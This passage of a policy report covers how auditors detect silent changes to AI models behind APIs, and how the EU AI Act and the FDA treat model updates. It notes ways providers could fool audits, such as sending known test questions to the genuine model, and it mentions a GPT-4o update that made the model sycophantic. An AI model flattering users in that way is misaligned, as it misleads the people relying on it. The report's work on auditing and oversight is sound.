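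Zhang and colleagues also used fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to specially chosen questions with the answers of known models. Of 24 endpoints (each is one model offered by one company), 11 failed this check. They caution that a match with another model supports a claim of substitution but does not prove it. An endpoint that passes once may also serve a different model the next day.

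Fingerprinting is designed to tell different models apart, so it can miss smaller changes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead compare two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the API and one from a trusted copy of the model. Their test can count how many word fragments, or tokens, two answers have in common at the same positions, and then calculate

average similarity of two API answers + average similarity of two trusted answers − 2 × average similarity of an API answer and a trusted answer

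If both sets of answers come from the same model, the test result should be close to zero. With about 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77 percent against a range of alterations. When Gao and colleagues applied it to four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the weights that Meta had released.

A provider that wants to hide a model substitution can probably do so. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several tests on models at reduced precision. Text classifiers that distinguish different models with about 98 percent accuracy did no better than guessing when asked to tell a reduced-precision model from the original. Benchmark scores barely changed. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2 percent on a knowledge test at full precision and 77.8 percent at reduced precision. When only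 20 percent of the answers came from the altered model, Gao's test detected the substitution no more often than it would raise a false alarm. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

An auditor can detect that a deployed model has changed more easily than establish which model is running. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly sends the letter "x" and records the probabilities that the model assigns to possible first tokens of its answer. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages over many requests. On a set of deliberately altered models, it had an AUC of 0.915, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Two older methods had AUCs of 0.67 and 0.88 and would cost $146 and $332 a year, respectively.

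They then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. Because they could not confirm these, they used a strict threshold of 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation. Of four companies they contacted about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. They detected no changes in 19 OpenAI endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, this result is compatible with up to about 0.4 detectable changes per endpoint per year.

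Only 23 percent of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers, returned these probabilities. A newer method, B3IT, needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). A model gives each token i a score zᵢ and chooses it with a probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where the temperature T controls randomness.

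Suppose a model gives two tokens the same score, and a small update raises one score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50 to 51 percent, which is very hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises from 50 to 99 percent. If the scores had not been close, the model would have given the same answer before and after the update. An auditor can find prompts that produce these ties by sending many short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce different answers.

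B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year, while the next-best text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost. Over 23 days, it found eight lasting changes on 53 live endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, showing that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, B3IT found no tied prompts on 22 percent, so it cannot monitor every service.

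An AUC of 0.9 does not tell an auditor how often to expect false alarms or missed changes. Those rates depend on where the auditor sets the threshold, and hourly checks create many chances for false alarms. These methods can also detect a single step of additional training, which may not change anything the audit measured, and they cannot distinguish a new model from new server software. They are therefore best used as a cheap way to decide when to repeat the audit.

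An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can check individual answers. Language models choose each token (a word or part of a word) using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the auditor uses the same seed to recalculate which token the model should have chosen at each step. The auditor can't expect every token to match, because small differences in arithmetic accumulate. In a test the paper cites, 1,000 identical requests to one model produced 80 different answers, even at its least random setting. But more than 98 percent of individual tokens matched in the paper's own experiments, and within 300 tokens the method could distinguish a copy compressed to 4-bit precision from the original with an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect.

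Anyone can do this for an openly released model. For GPT or Claude, only the provider has the weights, so an auditor would need secure access to them. Without that access, Facchini could not determine what had changed in the system offered under the name GPT-4.1.

### Hashes, trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs

A provider that cooperates can offer better evidence than any of these tests. The simplest form is a content hash, a short code calculated from a file. If any part of the file changes, so does the code. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployed version by such a hash and keeps old versions available, which no other company on the Scorecard did. An auditor can record the hash with the results, and a customer can later request that exact version. But the hash doesn't prove that the server used that file, so the customer still has to trust the host.

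Trusted hardware can fill this gap. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor whose contents the server's operator cannot secretly read or alter. The processor can sign a statement of what it has loaded, called an attestation, and customers can compare this with a published hash. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the audit itself inside such an environment. The provider loads its model and the auditor loads the test, and neither has to show its material to the other. A public registry records the signed results. Customers can then check that they are using the model that passed.

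This protection seems to slow models only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one chip with and without it. The protection reduced tokens per second by 15 percent for a single request but by only 3 percent when the server handled 64 requests at once, which is closer to commercial use. The slowdown could be different for larger models that run across many chips. Customers must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone has to publish reliable hashes of both the model and the software that runs it.

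Cryptographic proofs do not rely on the chip manufacturer. A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran a particular model on a particular input without revealing the weights. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) splits the calculation into layers that the provider can prove separately, though an auditor must check every layer to get the full guarantee.

These proofs are still slow to generate. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and reports that generating a proof takes about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, so a 500-token answer would need about 10 seconds to seven and a half minutes of additional computing. Among systems with a reported baseline, running the model with a proof is between 10 and 1,000 times slower than running it without one. Checking a proof takes from milliseconds to seconds.

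A provider can reduce the computing time a proof requires by proving only part of the model's calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only the values along one path through the network. The earlier system zkLLM needed 388 seconds to produce a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model. The faster method's proof is larger, about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and it leaves the rest of the calculation unchecked.

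Auditors could also request full proofs for a random sample of answers. If proofs made computing 300 times slower, proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 30 percent to the provider's computing. Suppose the provider had to commit to its calculations before learning which answers the auditor would choose. If it had used a cheaper model for 20 percent of its answers, a sample of 20 would have an almost 99 percent chance of including at least one of those answers. Cai and colleagues found that a statistical test failed to detect substitution at that rate.

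Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs cover only the components that the provider includes. If a filter or document search runs on another server, a customer can have proof that the right model is running and still receive answers that the audited system would not have given. These methods also confirm only which model is running and don't measure its quality, so a biased model can pass. Because any change to a file changes its hash, even a minor bug fix would produce a mismatch with the audited version, whether or not it affected anything the auditor had measured.

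## When does an update require a new approval?

Legislators need a rule for which updates require a new approval. Requiring one for every change would make even trivial bug fixes slow and expensive, but a law that ignored updates would let a provider replace an approved product with a quite different one. The broadest attempt at such a rule so far is the EU AI Act's concept of "substantial modification".

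### The EU test

Osborne Clarke reproduces the Act as amended in July 2026. Under Article 3(23), a change to an AI system is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

1. It happens after the system goes on the market or into use.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
3. It affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

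The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current user.

The second condition gives providers a way to avoid reassessment. Article 43(4) confirms this for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider fixed them in advance and described them in the technical documentation, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant. The maker of the sepsis predictor might state, for example, that it will retrain the model every quarter and release the result only if sensitivity stays above 78 percent. (The FDA authorises similar plans for medical devices.)

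*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), points out that the scope of the first assessment is a strategic choice. A provider that plans for many changes has more to test at the start but will need fewer reassessments later.

CERRE traces the concept to older EU product law. Under the Commission's 2022 "Blue Guide" to that law, a modified product counts as new if the original risk assessment did not cover the change and the change creates a different hazard or increases the risk. Under the guide, the maker need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

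The cost of a new assessment depends on the product. Reassessing the sepsis predictor would normally involve a notified body, but Article 43(2) lets the provider of a hiring tool assess its own system without one. A "new approval" for a hiring tool therefore means that the provider repeats its own checks, which costs less than an outside review but gives customers and applicants less assurance.

### When a customer becomes the provider

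Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider, as long as the system remains high-risk. A company also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer that builds a résumé-ranking tool on a general chatbot is therefore a provider, even if it has not trained any model.

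The new provider takes over the legal duties, including the conformity assessment. The original provider must normally help by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. An employer's human resources department that alters a product it bought could therefore acquire duties designed for a software company.

The position is less clear when nobody decides to use AI for hiring. CERRE describes a company that gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. HR staff start by asking it to summarise résumés, and some later ask it to compare candidates systematically. There is no initial assessment to compare this use with. CERRE warns that a low threshold here would turn many ordinary employers into providers of high-risk systems.

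### Application dates and missing guidelines

No authority has yet applied the test to a real update, because the high-risk duties have not started. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the Act's preamble, a significant design change is in substance the same as a substantial modification. A vendor that lawfully sells even one unit of a hiring tool before December 2027 can keep selling the same model indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. A significant change makes an exempt product subject to all the high-risk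 duties at once, so its vendor has a strong reason to leave the design alone or to argue that each change is minor.

The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification in its list of planned documents, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. So far it has published a draft on which systems are high-risk, which Duball, in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, dates to 19 May 2026, after a February deadline. That draft deals only with classification (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). CERRE still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming in June, and no draft of them seems to have appeared by early December.

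### Four changes to a hiring tool

CERRE tests the definition on a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department later uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. These changes are probably a substantial modification, because recruitment and promotion are separate entries on the Act's list of high-risk uses and nobody assessed the tool with the new data or the video feature. The retailer would become the provider. CERRE then considers four smaller changes that are harder to classify.

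In the first case, the retailer uses the unchanged tool for all its vacancies, including management jobs. The purpose is still recruitment, so the tool stays under the same entry on the list. But under the Act, a tool's intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation, including the specific context of use. If those documents mention only entry-level shop jobs, ranking applicants for management jobs falls outside what the vendor assessed, and the tool's error rates may not hold for those applicants. CERRE wants guidance on how far a use can expand within one entry before the change becomes substantial.

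Another problem is that Article 3(23) covers "a change to an AI system", and the retailer has arguably changed only how it uses the system. If so, it might be breaching its duty to follow the vendor's instructions, but nobody would have to carry out a new conformity assessment.

The second case is routine retraining, in which the HR department periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. If the vendor planned for this in its assessment and the results stay within the limits it set, the retraining is not a substantial modification. It probably makes little difference whether a model retrained once a year "continues to learn" in the sense of Article 43(4), because Article 3(23) already excludes planned changes of any kind.

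If the vendor did not plan for retraining, the dispute is over what counts as affecting compliance. Retraining may slightly change the tool's accuracy for different demographic groups. A strict reading of the definition might cover any measurable change that bears on a requirement, whereas CERRE suggests criteria that require performance or bias to be "significantly affected". The retailer cannot avoid the dispute by writing its own plan afterwards, because only the provider's initial assessment counts. Yet if the change is found to affect compliance, the retailer would become the provider, because it did the retraining.

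In the third case, the HR department uses the vendor's settings page to change the weight of each criterion and lower the score needed for the shortlist. No code or training data changes, but these settings are part of the system, like the sepsis predictor's alert threshold, and they can affect who gets an interview. Suppose the tool originally shortlists 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women. With more weight on unbroken employment, it shortlists 32 percent of men and 20 percent of women, so the women's rate falls from 80 to 63 percent of the men's.

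The vendor expected customers to use the settings page, but it may have tested only the default settings. It is unclear whether offering a control amounts to foreseeing every result of using it. A vendor could avoid most of this uncertainty by restricting the controls to a range it has tested.

Finally, the vendor replaces the tool's underlying language model with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's predictive accuracy. The vendor is clearly responsible, because it made the change and remains the provider. Of the four changes, this one is probably the most likely to count as substantial if the vendor did not plan for it.

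It is unclear whether a vendor can plan for a model that did not exist at the time of the assessment. The vendor could specify tests that any replacement must pass, but the tests might not cover everything that changes. In Facchini's audit of simulated investment decisions, the old and new models had different patterns of bias in all four pairs, so a vendor that checked only accuracy could miss a new bias. An upgrade that only improves results is also hard to classify. The Act's definition covers changes that affect compliance, without specifying whether they must make it worse, while the Blue Guide's criterion is a new hazard or a higher risk.

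If the vendor requests the model by an alias instead of a fixed snapshot, it may not know that the model has changed. The vendor would presumably still have the duty to reassess.

It can also be unclear when an update takes effect. Providers often try out a new version on a random share of users' requests. CERRE notes that this could count either as development work, which the Act exempts, or as deployment of a modified system. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act allows such testing for high-risk systems, subject to requirements that include a testing plan, registration and informed consent.

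CERRE recommends that the Commission publish examples of changes that do and do not require a new approval, as EU guidance on medical-device software already does. Examples would help more with changes whose effects are known beforehand, such as correcting a spelling mistake in a menu, than with retraining or a new model, where someone has to measure the effects before classifying the change.

### The compute threshold for general-purpose models

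The Commission uses a different test for companies that modify another developer's general-purpose model, such as a large language model. A company becomes the provider of the modified model if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, meaning the number of calculations used to train it.

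Few companies will reach that threshold. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of training text. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, another company would have to train it on about 5 trillion more. A vendor that fine-tuned it on 100 million tokens of résumés and job descriptions would use 1/50,000 of that amount.

The threshold determines only who counts as the provider of the model. A hiring vendor whose changes fall far below it may still have substantially modified a high-risk system and need a new conformity assessment.

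Compute appeals to regulators because companies can calculate it before training starts, and nobody has to agree on how to test behaviour. But it is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. Casper and colleagues reported that training on just a few examples can sometimes undo a model's safety training. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the compute threshold applies mainly to fine-tuning and leaves out many changes companies make when deploying a model.

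Editing a system prompt, removing a filter or connecting a new tool uses no training compute. An assistant that can send emails and make payments can do much more damage than one with the same weights that only writes text. Anthropic's April 2026 instruction to Claude Code also reduced performance without any training.

### Three triggers for disclosure and re-evaluation

Abraham and Bucknall propose judging changes by their effects and by which components the provider altered. Their system has three triggers, each with its own duty:

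| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A benchmark result moves past a set threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or a dangerous ability appears for the first time | Evaluate the model again in full, and possibly reconsider its status under Article 25 |
| Behavioural drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move past a calibrated threshold, for example in their meaning or in how reliably they follow a required format | Update the documentation |
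| Component change | The provider changes the system prompt, filters, document retrieval, routing, tools, computing per answer, or the way the system splits text into tokens | Log the change and disclose it within a fixed period |

An advantage of this system is that small changes don't have to trigger large obligations. A provider that edits a system prompt would have to disclose the edit, but would have to repeat its safety evaluation only if test results also changed.

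Abraham and Bucknall describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative but give no figures, and choosing them would be difficult. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of benchmark questions correctly, and a tester draws 500 new questions for each run. Two runs of the unchanged model would differ by more than two percentage points about 40 percent of the time, and by more than five points about 4 percent of the time. A two-point threshold would therefore often flag a model that had not changed, and raising it to five points would miss many real declines.

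Whether an update triggers a new approval also depends on what the tests cover. OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy, so a capability trigger based on them would probably have missed the problem with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. A drift trigger might have caught it, because it can detect changes in a model's answers even if no one has defined the fault in advance. But the prompts would have had to include the kind of personal conversation in which the model had become too agreeable.

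Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge the objection that providers could tune their models to the tests. A provider might keep a model's answers stable on the reference prompts while its behaviour changed elsewhere. Regulators could reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by rotating the questions or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret. Rotation also makes small changes harder to detect, because new questions add the random variation in the example above.

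The component trigger is harder to avoid by tuning, because it depends on what the provider changed and not on a test score. But it relies on providers to report honestly, since outsiders usually cannot see a system prompt or filter. It would also produce a great many notices, most of them about changes that make no practical difference. The proposal works best for hosted services, because once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can modify a copy, and the developer may never learn of it.

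### Models that learn separately for each user

These tests assume that a provider releases a version that many people then use. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) considers what would happen if models also learned from their users. Some products already store notes about a user, but that does not change the model's weights. When Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025, no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use. If one did, there could be at least as many versions of the model as users.

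An audit before release would then describe only the version that every copy started from. A copy at a university laboratory might gradually become better at helping with dangerous biology, and the user of another copy might weaken a safeguard without meaning to. The compute used in the original training would also become a less reliable guide to what each copy could do.

If 10,000 employers each had their own version of a hiring tool, testing every version would take 3 million trials, because ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100 would take 300 trials without a failure for each version.

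Individual learning also makes it harder to decide who is responsible. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that effectively prevents its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurance, and an insurance agent's daily use then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but has little ability to detect or prevent it, while the developer that has the expertise no longer controls what the model learns.

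The AI Act has no obvious answer to this. A tool that assesses risk or sets prices for life or health insurance is high-risk, so the agent might become its provider under Article 25 without knowing that anything had changed, although it is unclear whether someone who merely uses a product "makes" a modification to it. The developer could instead rely on Article 43(4) and specify in advance what each copy may learn, but it would then need a way to check that thousands of copies had stayed within those limits.

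Wilf-Townsend expects pressure to monitor individual copies continuously, which could expose what users have taught them, or to regulate how developers let their models change. He stresses that this is speculative, and that continual learning may be little more than a better memory.

### Too many reassessments or too few

If the threshold for a new assessment is too low, providers will spend much of their time reassessing. Under such a threshold, a hiring vendor that adopted every model released under the name "deepseek-chat" would have needed a new assessment about every two months. Some vendors would respond by staying on an old model, even one with known faults.

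Requiring a new approval is most worrying for repairs, because it could delay them. Anthropic withdrew its harmful instruction to Claude Code after four days, and the fault could have lasted longer if an assessment had been required first. The Blue Guide allows makers to treat software updates and repairs as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. But a repair to a serious fault may well not qualify, because its purpose is to affect compliance.

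If the threshold is too high, a system can change greatly without any single update crossing it. Suppose the sepsis predictor's maker needs a new assessment only when an update reduces sensitivity by more than two percentage points. Eight updates that each reduced it by one point would lower sensitivity from 80 to 72 percent without requiring a new assessment.

CERRE would rather the rule be too permissive than too strict. It argues that routine updates should normally not count as substantial modifications, because providers might otherwise avoid improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, and companies like these would benefit from a permissive rule, though CERRE states that the views are the author's own. As a safeguard, CERRE suggests periodically checking whether many small updates have together amounted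 to a substantial modification, but cautions that this would add to the compliance burden.

Comparing each new version with the one originally assessed, instead of with its immediate predecessor, would achieve much of this with little extra effort. In the sepsis example, the third update would trigger a reassessment. AEGIS includes a check of this kind. However, the comparison's reliability depends on its test set, and old patient records may no longer represent the people the hospital treats.

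It is debatable whether the AI Act already requires such a comparison. Article 3(23) refers to the initial conformity assessment, which suggests that the original version is the reference point, but also to "a change", which suggests that each update is judged separately.

When a notified body certifies AI in a product such as a medical device, the certificate lasts no more than five years, and renewing it requires a reassessment. A hiring vendor that assesses its own tool receives no such certificate. It must monitor the tool, but has no fixed deadline for reassessing it unless an update counts as substantial.

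## Who can answer for a system built from several suppliers' parts?

The AI Act's test for a substantial modification looks at one AI system at a time, but organisations often connect products from several companies. CERRE describes a hospital that uses four AI systems for surgical patients, each from a different vendor and each with its own conformity assessment. The hospital's clinical information system passes results from one to the next:

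- **System A** estimates each patient's risk of death or a major complication within 30 days of the operation.
- **System B** suggests doses of anaesthetic during surgery, and is more cautious with patients to whom System A gives a high risk score.
- **System C** monitors vital signs on the ward and alerts staff when a patient deteriorates. It applies a tighter alert threshold to patients with a high score from System A, and a looser one to the rest to limit false alarms.
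- **System D** helps staff allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from the probability of deterioration that System C calculates.

System A's vendor then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had planned for this kind of update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But Systems B and C now receive scores unlike those their vendors tested them with, and System C may perform worse even though nobody has altered it.

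### How a better score can lead to worse alerts

CERRE gives no figures, so these are invented. Suppose the hospital operates on 2,000 patients, 80 of whom deteriorate. System C treats a patient as high-risk if System A's score is at least 12 percent. The tight threshold catches 90 percent of deteriorations and the loose one catches 60 percent.

The old version of System A gave 200 elderly patients a score of 15 percent, although only 10 percent of them deteriorate. The new version correctly gives them 10 percent, which moves them below System C's cut-off.

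| Patients | Number | Deteriorate | Caught before the update | Caught after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score from both versions | 200 | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| Elderly, score falls from 15% to 10% | 200 | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Low score from both versions | 1,600 | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| All | 2,000 | 80 | 66 (82.5%) | 60 (75%) |

If System C had to catch 80 percent of deteriorations to pass its assessment, it now catches too few on the ward. Yet it would pass again if its vendor repeated the original test, because the test records contain System A's old scores. System A passes its own test with a better result than before. System B still suggests the right dose for each score, so it passes too, although 200 patients now get less cautious suggestions.

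The looser threshold also gives nurses 27 fewer false alarms about the elderly group, if it flags 5 percent of patients who stay well and the tight one flags 20 percent. A hospital might accept six more missed deteriorations in exchange, but here nobody has made that decision. System C's vendor could restore the old alerts by lowering the cut-off to 10 percent, if it knew the scores had changed.

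### Why component tests do not add up to a system test

System C's cut-off suited the old version of System A but not the new one, and testing either product alone would not reveal the mismatch. Errors in different components can also coincide. Before the update, System A gave a low score to 25 percent of the patients who went on to deteriorate, and System C missed 17.5 percent of all deteriorations. If these errors were independent, they would coincide in about 4 percent of deteriorating patients. The actual figure is 10 percent (8 of 80), because patients with a low score from System A get the looser threshold.

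Shared inputs have a similar effect. Systems B and C both use vital signs, so one faulty blood-pressure monitor could mislead both about the same patient. If two components have error rates p and q, the probability that both fail is

pq + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two components' errors. If each component has an error rate of 10 percent, both fail for 1 percent of patients when ρ is 0, 5.5 percent when it is 0.5 and 10 percent when it is 1. Separate tests can measure p and q, but measuring ρ requires running both components on the same patients.

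The number of possible combinations is another obstacle. If each of the four vendors supports three versions and each version has five settings, there are 15⁴, or 50,625, combinations. A hospital needs to test only the combination it uses, but if every vendor issues an update each quarter, that combination will last about three weeks on average. Rao and colleagues note that benchmarks, the most common tool for evaluating AI, do not currently measure the situations that arise when models are embedded in larger systems and workflows.

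### Who knows about a change, and who has to report it

In the hospital example, no organisation has all the information it would need to foresee the problem:

| Organisation | What it knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of System A | What the update changed and which patients' scores fell | That System C uses the scores |
| Vendor of System C | The cut-off and the reason for it | That the scores have changed |
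| Hospital | Which products it has connected, and what happens to patients | How the update affects System C's alerts |

Knowledge about services built on language models is divided in much the same way. The model's supplier knows about updates, the application builder knows the instructions and settings, and the deployer sees the outcomes. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a companion to CERRE's paper, Schnurr (2026) points out that builders may not know who all their indirect suppliers are. Those suppliers may not know that a high-risk system uses their product.

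Under the current text of Article 25(4) of the AI Act, given in the Commission's AI Act Service Desk entry *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added AI models to the list by name and made breaches punishable by fines.

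This duty fits the hospital's situation poorly. System A's vendor sells to the hospital, which is a deployer, and may have no dealings with System C's vendor. One could argue that System C "uses" System A, so the two vendors need an agreement. But Schnurr recommends applying the duty only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system, in which case the vendors would owe each other nothing. CERRE adds that the Act contains little on how companies should notify one another of modifications.

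The monitoring duty in the European Union's *Article 72* comes closer to addressing the problem. Under paragraph 2, a provider's monitoring must include, "where relevant", an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems. System C's vendor would therefore have to examine how System A's scores affect System C's alerts. But the vendor needs outcome data from the hospital, and even with that data it would take a long time to detect the effect. By the usual sample-size formula, reliably detecting a fall from 82.5 to 75 percent takes about 220 deteriorations, or some 5,500 patients, and the vendor would then still have to find the cause.

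Each vendor also monitors only its own product. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as summarised by the law firm Arthur Cox, would treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. This would stop companies from escaping the high-risk rules by splitting a product into parts. However, the rule covers classification and does not settle who is the provider of the combined system. The hospital is an obvious candidate because it connected the four systems, but it is unclear whether connecting products amounts to developing a new one.

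### Agents that choose their components while running

The hospital can at least list its four systems. An AI agent, which plans and carries out tasks using software tools and online services, may select different components for each task. Schnurr describes a financial adviser that combines separate agents for data analysis, trading analysis, execution and risk evaluation, each with its own model. Agents also call outside services, such as search engines, whose results directly affect what the agents do next.

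Suppose a hiring agent checks applicants' qualifications. For one applicant it searches a university's website, and for another it uses a translation service and a professional register. If it makes five calls and can choose from 20 tools each time, there are 3.2 million possible sequences. An assessor can test a sample of them and check the limits on what the agent may do, but cannot examine in advance the sequence each applicant will get. Search results may also change from day to day, and the records of a single decision may be spread across several companies.

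Schnurr considers written agreements infeasible when an agent first connects to a service while running, since the service's operator may not know what is calling it. The exemption for open-source components does not help, because most web services are free to use but not open source. Limiting the duty to suppliers with direct contracts would relieve these operators, which seems reasonable for a search engine with millions of users. But it would also leave the agent's provider responsible for inputs from suppliers that have no duty to give it information.

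CERRE also points out that an agent with access to a company's internal systems might take on a high-risk task, such as comparing staff for promotion, as part of a broader assignment. Nobody would then have decided to change the system's purpose, which is the step that would make the company its provider. An earlier paper, CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), observes that agents shift much of the relevant risk to choices about deployment. One such choice is to restrict an agent to a fixed list of services. The provider would then know the possible components again, but the agent would be less capable and the services on the list could still change.

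### Notice of changes, and suppliers' objections

Contracts could require suppliers to announce changes. Schnurr distinguishes "push" arrangements, in which the supplier provides information without being asked, from "pull" arrangements, in which the customer requests it. Updates require a push arrangement, because a customer cannot ask about a change it has not heard of. Pull arrangements are better suited to investigating an incident.

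The content of the notice matters as much as its timing. A notice of "improved accuracy for elderly patients" sounds like good news, so the hospital would probably do nothing. A notice that many elderly patients' scores would fall from 15 to 10 percent would alert System C's vendor to check its cut-off, if the hospital forwarded it.

Schnurr favours having each company inform its direct customers under existing contracts, because a builder cannot realistically sign an agreement with every indirect supplier. However, a notice stops at the first company that is not contractually required to pass it on. Companies may also give less notice than they promise, as OpenAI and Mistral did with the models in Facchini's audit.

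Suppliers object to the cost of these duties. If 5,000 customers each sent one question a year that took two hours to answer, a supplier would need about six full-time employees to reply. Schnurr warns that too many broad or speculative requests could delay answers to legitimate ones, and that some suppliers might stop serving high-risk uses such as medicine. To prevent this, Schnurr would limit requests to what a specific legal duty requires, and allow more probing questions about components that have more influence on the system's risks. The objection is much weaker for update notices, because a supplier can send the same notice to every customer.

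Confidentiality is the other main concern, as it is when auditors ask for access. Suppliers may regard code, model weights and performance results as commercially sensitive, and details of security flaws could help attackers. Schnurr suggests publishing general information, sharing more sensitive material under confidentiality agreements, and giving the most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party. The Act does not yet provide a separate legal basis for giving material to a regulator or third party in this way. These concerns are serious for weights and security flaws, but a supplier can warn that certain patients' scores will fall without disclosing either.

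### Inventories, joint tests and an accountable integrator

An inventory lists the models, versions, data sources and services that make up a system. For the hospital, a list of names and version numbers would show that System A had changed but not that the change affected System C. The inventory would also have to record which products use which outputs, and for what purpose. For an agent that chooses its own tools, a complete inventory is possible only after each task.

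A test of the assembled system would be more informative. Before installing the update, the hospital could run the new version of System A on last year's patients and feed the new scores into a copy of System C. It would see, without waiting for anyone to deteriorate, that 200 patients had moved below the cut-off. Estimating the harm would be harder, because last year's outcomes partly reflect the care patients received after the old alerts. The hospital would also need early access to the update and a test copy of System C. With 16 updates a year, it would probably have to automate the comparison and reserve closer review for updates that move many patients across the cut-off.

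The main argument for making one organisation accountable for the whole system is that somebody has to receive the notices, maintain the inventory and run these tests. This integrator could be the hospital, the supplier of its clinical information system or one of the four vendors. The integrator would need contractual rights to receive advance notice, get access for testing and postpone an update. Without them, it would be accountable for changes it could not detect or prevent.

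A large hospital might be able to negotiate such terms, but a small one probably could not. The small hospital could instead buy all four systems from one vendor, which would make responsibility clearer but leave it with less choice and more dependence on that vendor. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Article 25, and CERRE wants them to explain how to divide responsibility between the companies that make the components and the organisation that combines them.

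## Can updates be approved in advance?

If a regulator had to review each of the surgical hospital's 16 updates a year, the hospital would spend much of its time waiting for approval. The regulator can instead decide in advance which changes a manufacturer may make and how it must test them. The FDA does this through the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which it authorises together with a medical device.

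### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA proposed such plans in a discussion paper in April 2019, when every AI product it had authorised was locked. Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a maker needs no new application for a change consistent with an authorised plan. FDA officials explained in a January 2025 webinar, *Final Guidance*, that the section applies to devices of every kind and that the plans are optional.

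The FDA issued draft guidance for AI products in April 2023 and a final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024), in December 2024. In August 2025 it issued another final version under the same title (FDA, 2025), with the same three-part plan. This version also includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

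### The three parts of a plan

Suppose the maker of the sepsis predictor wants to retrain it every quarter and make it work with more brands of blood analyser. Under the December 2024 text, the maker's plan would have three parts.

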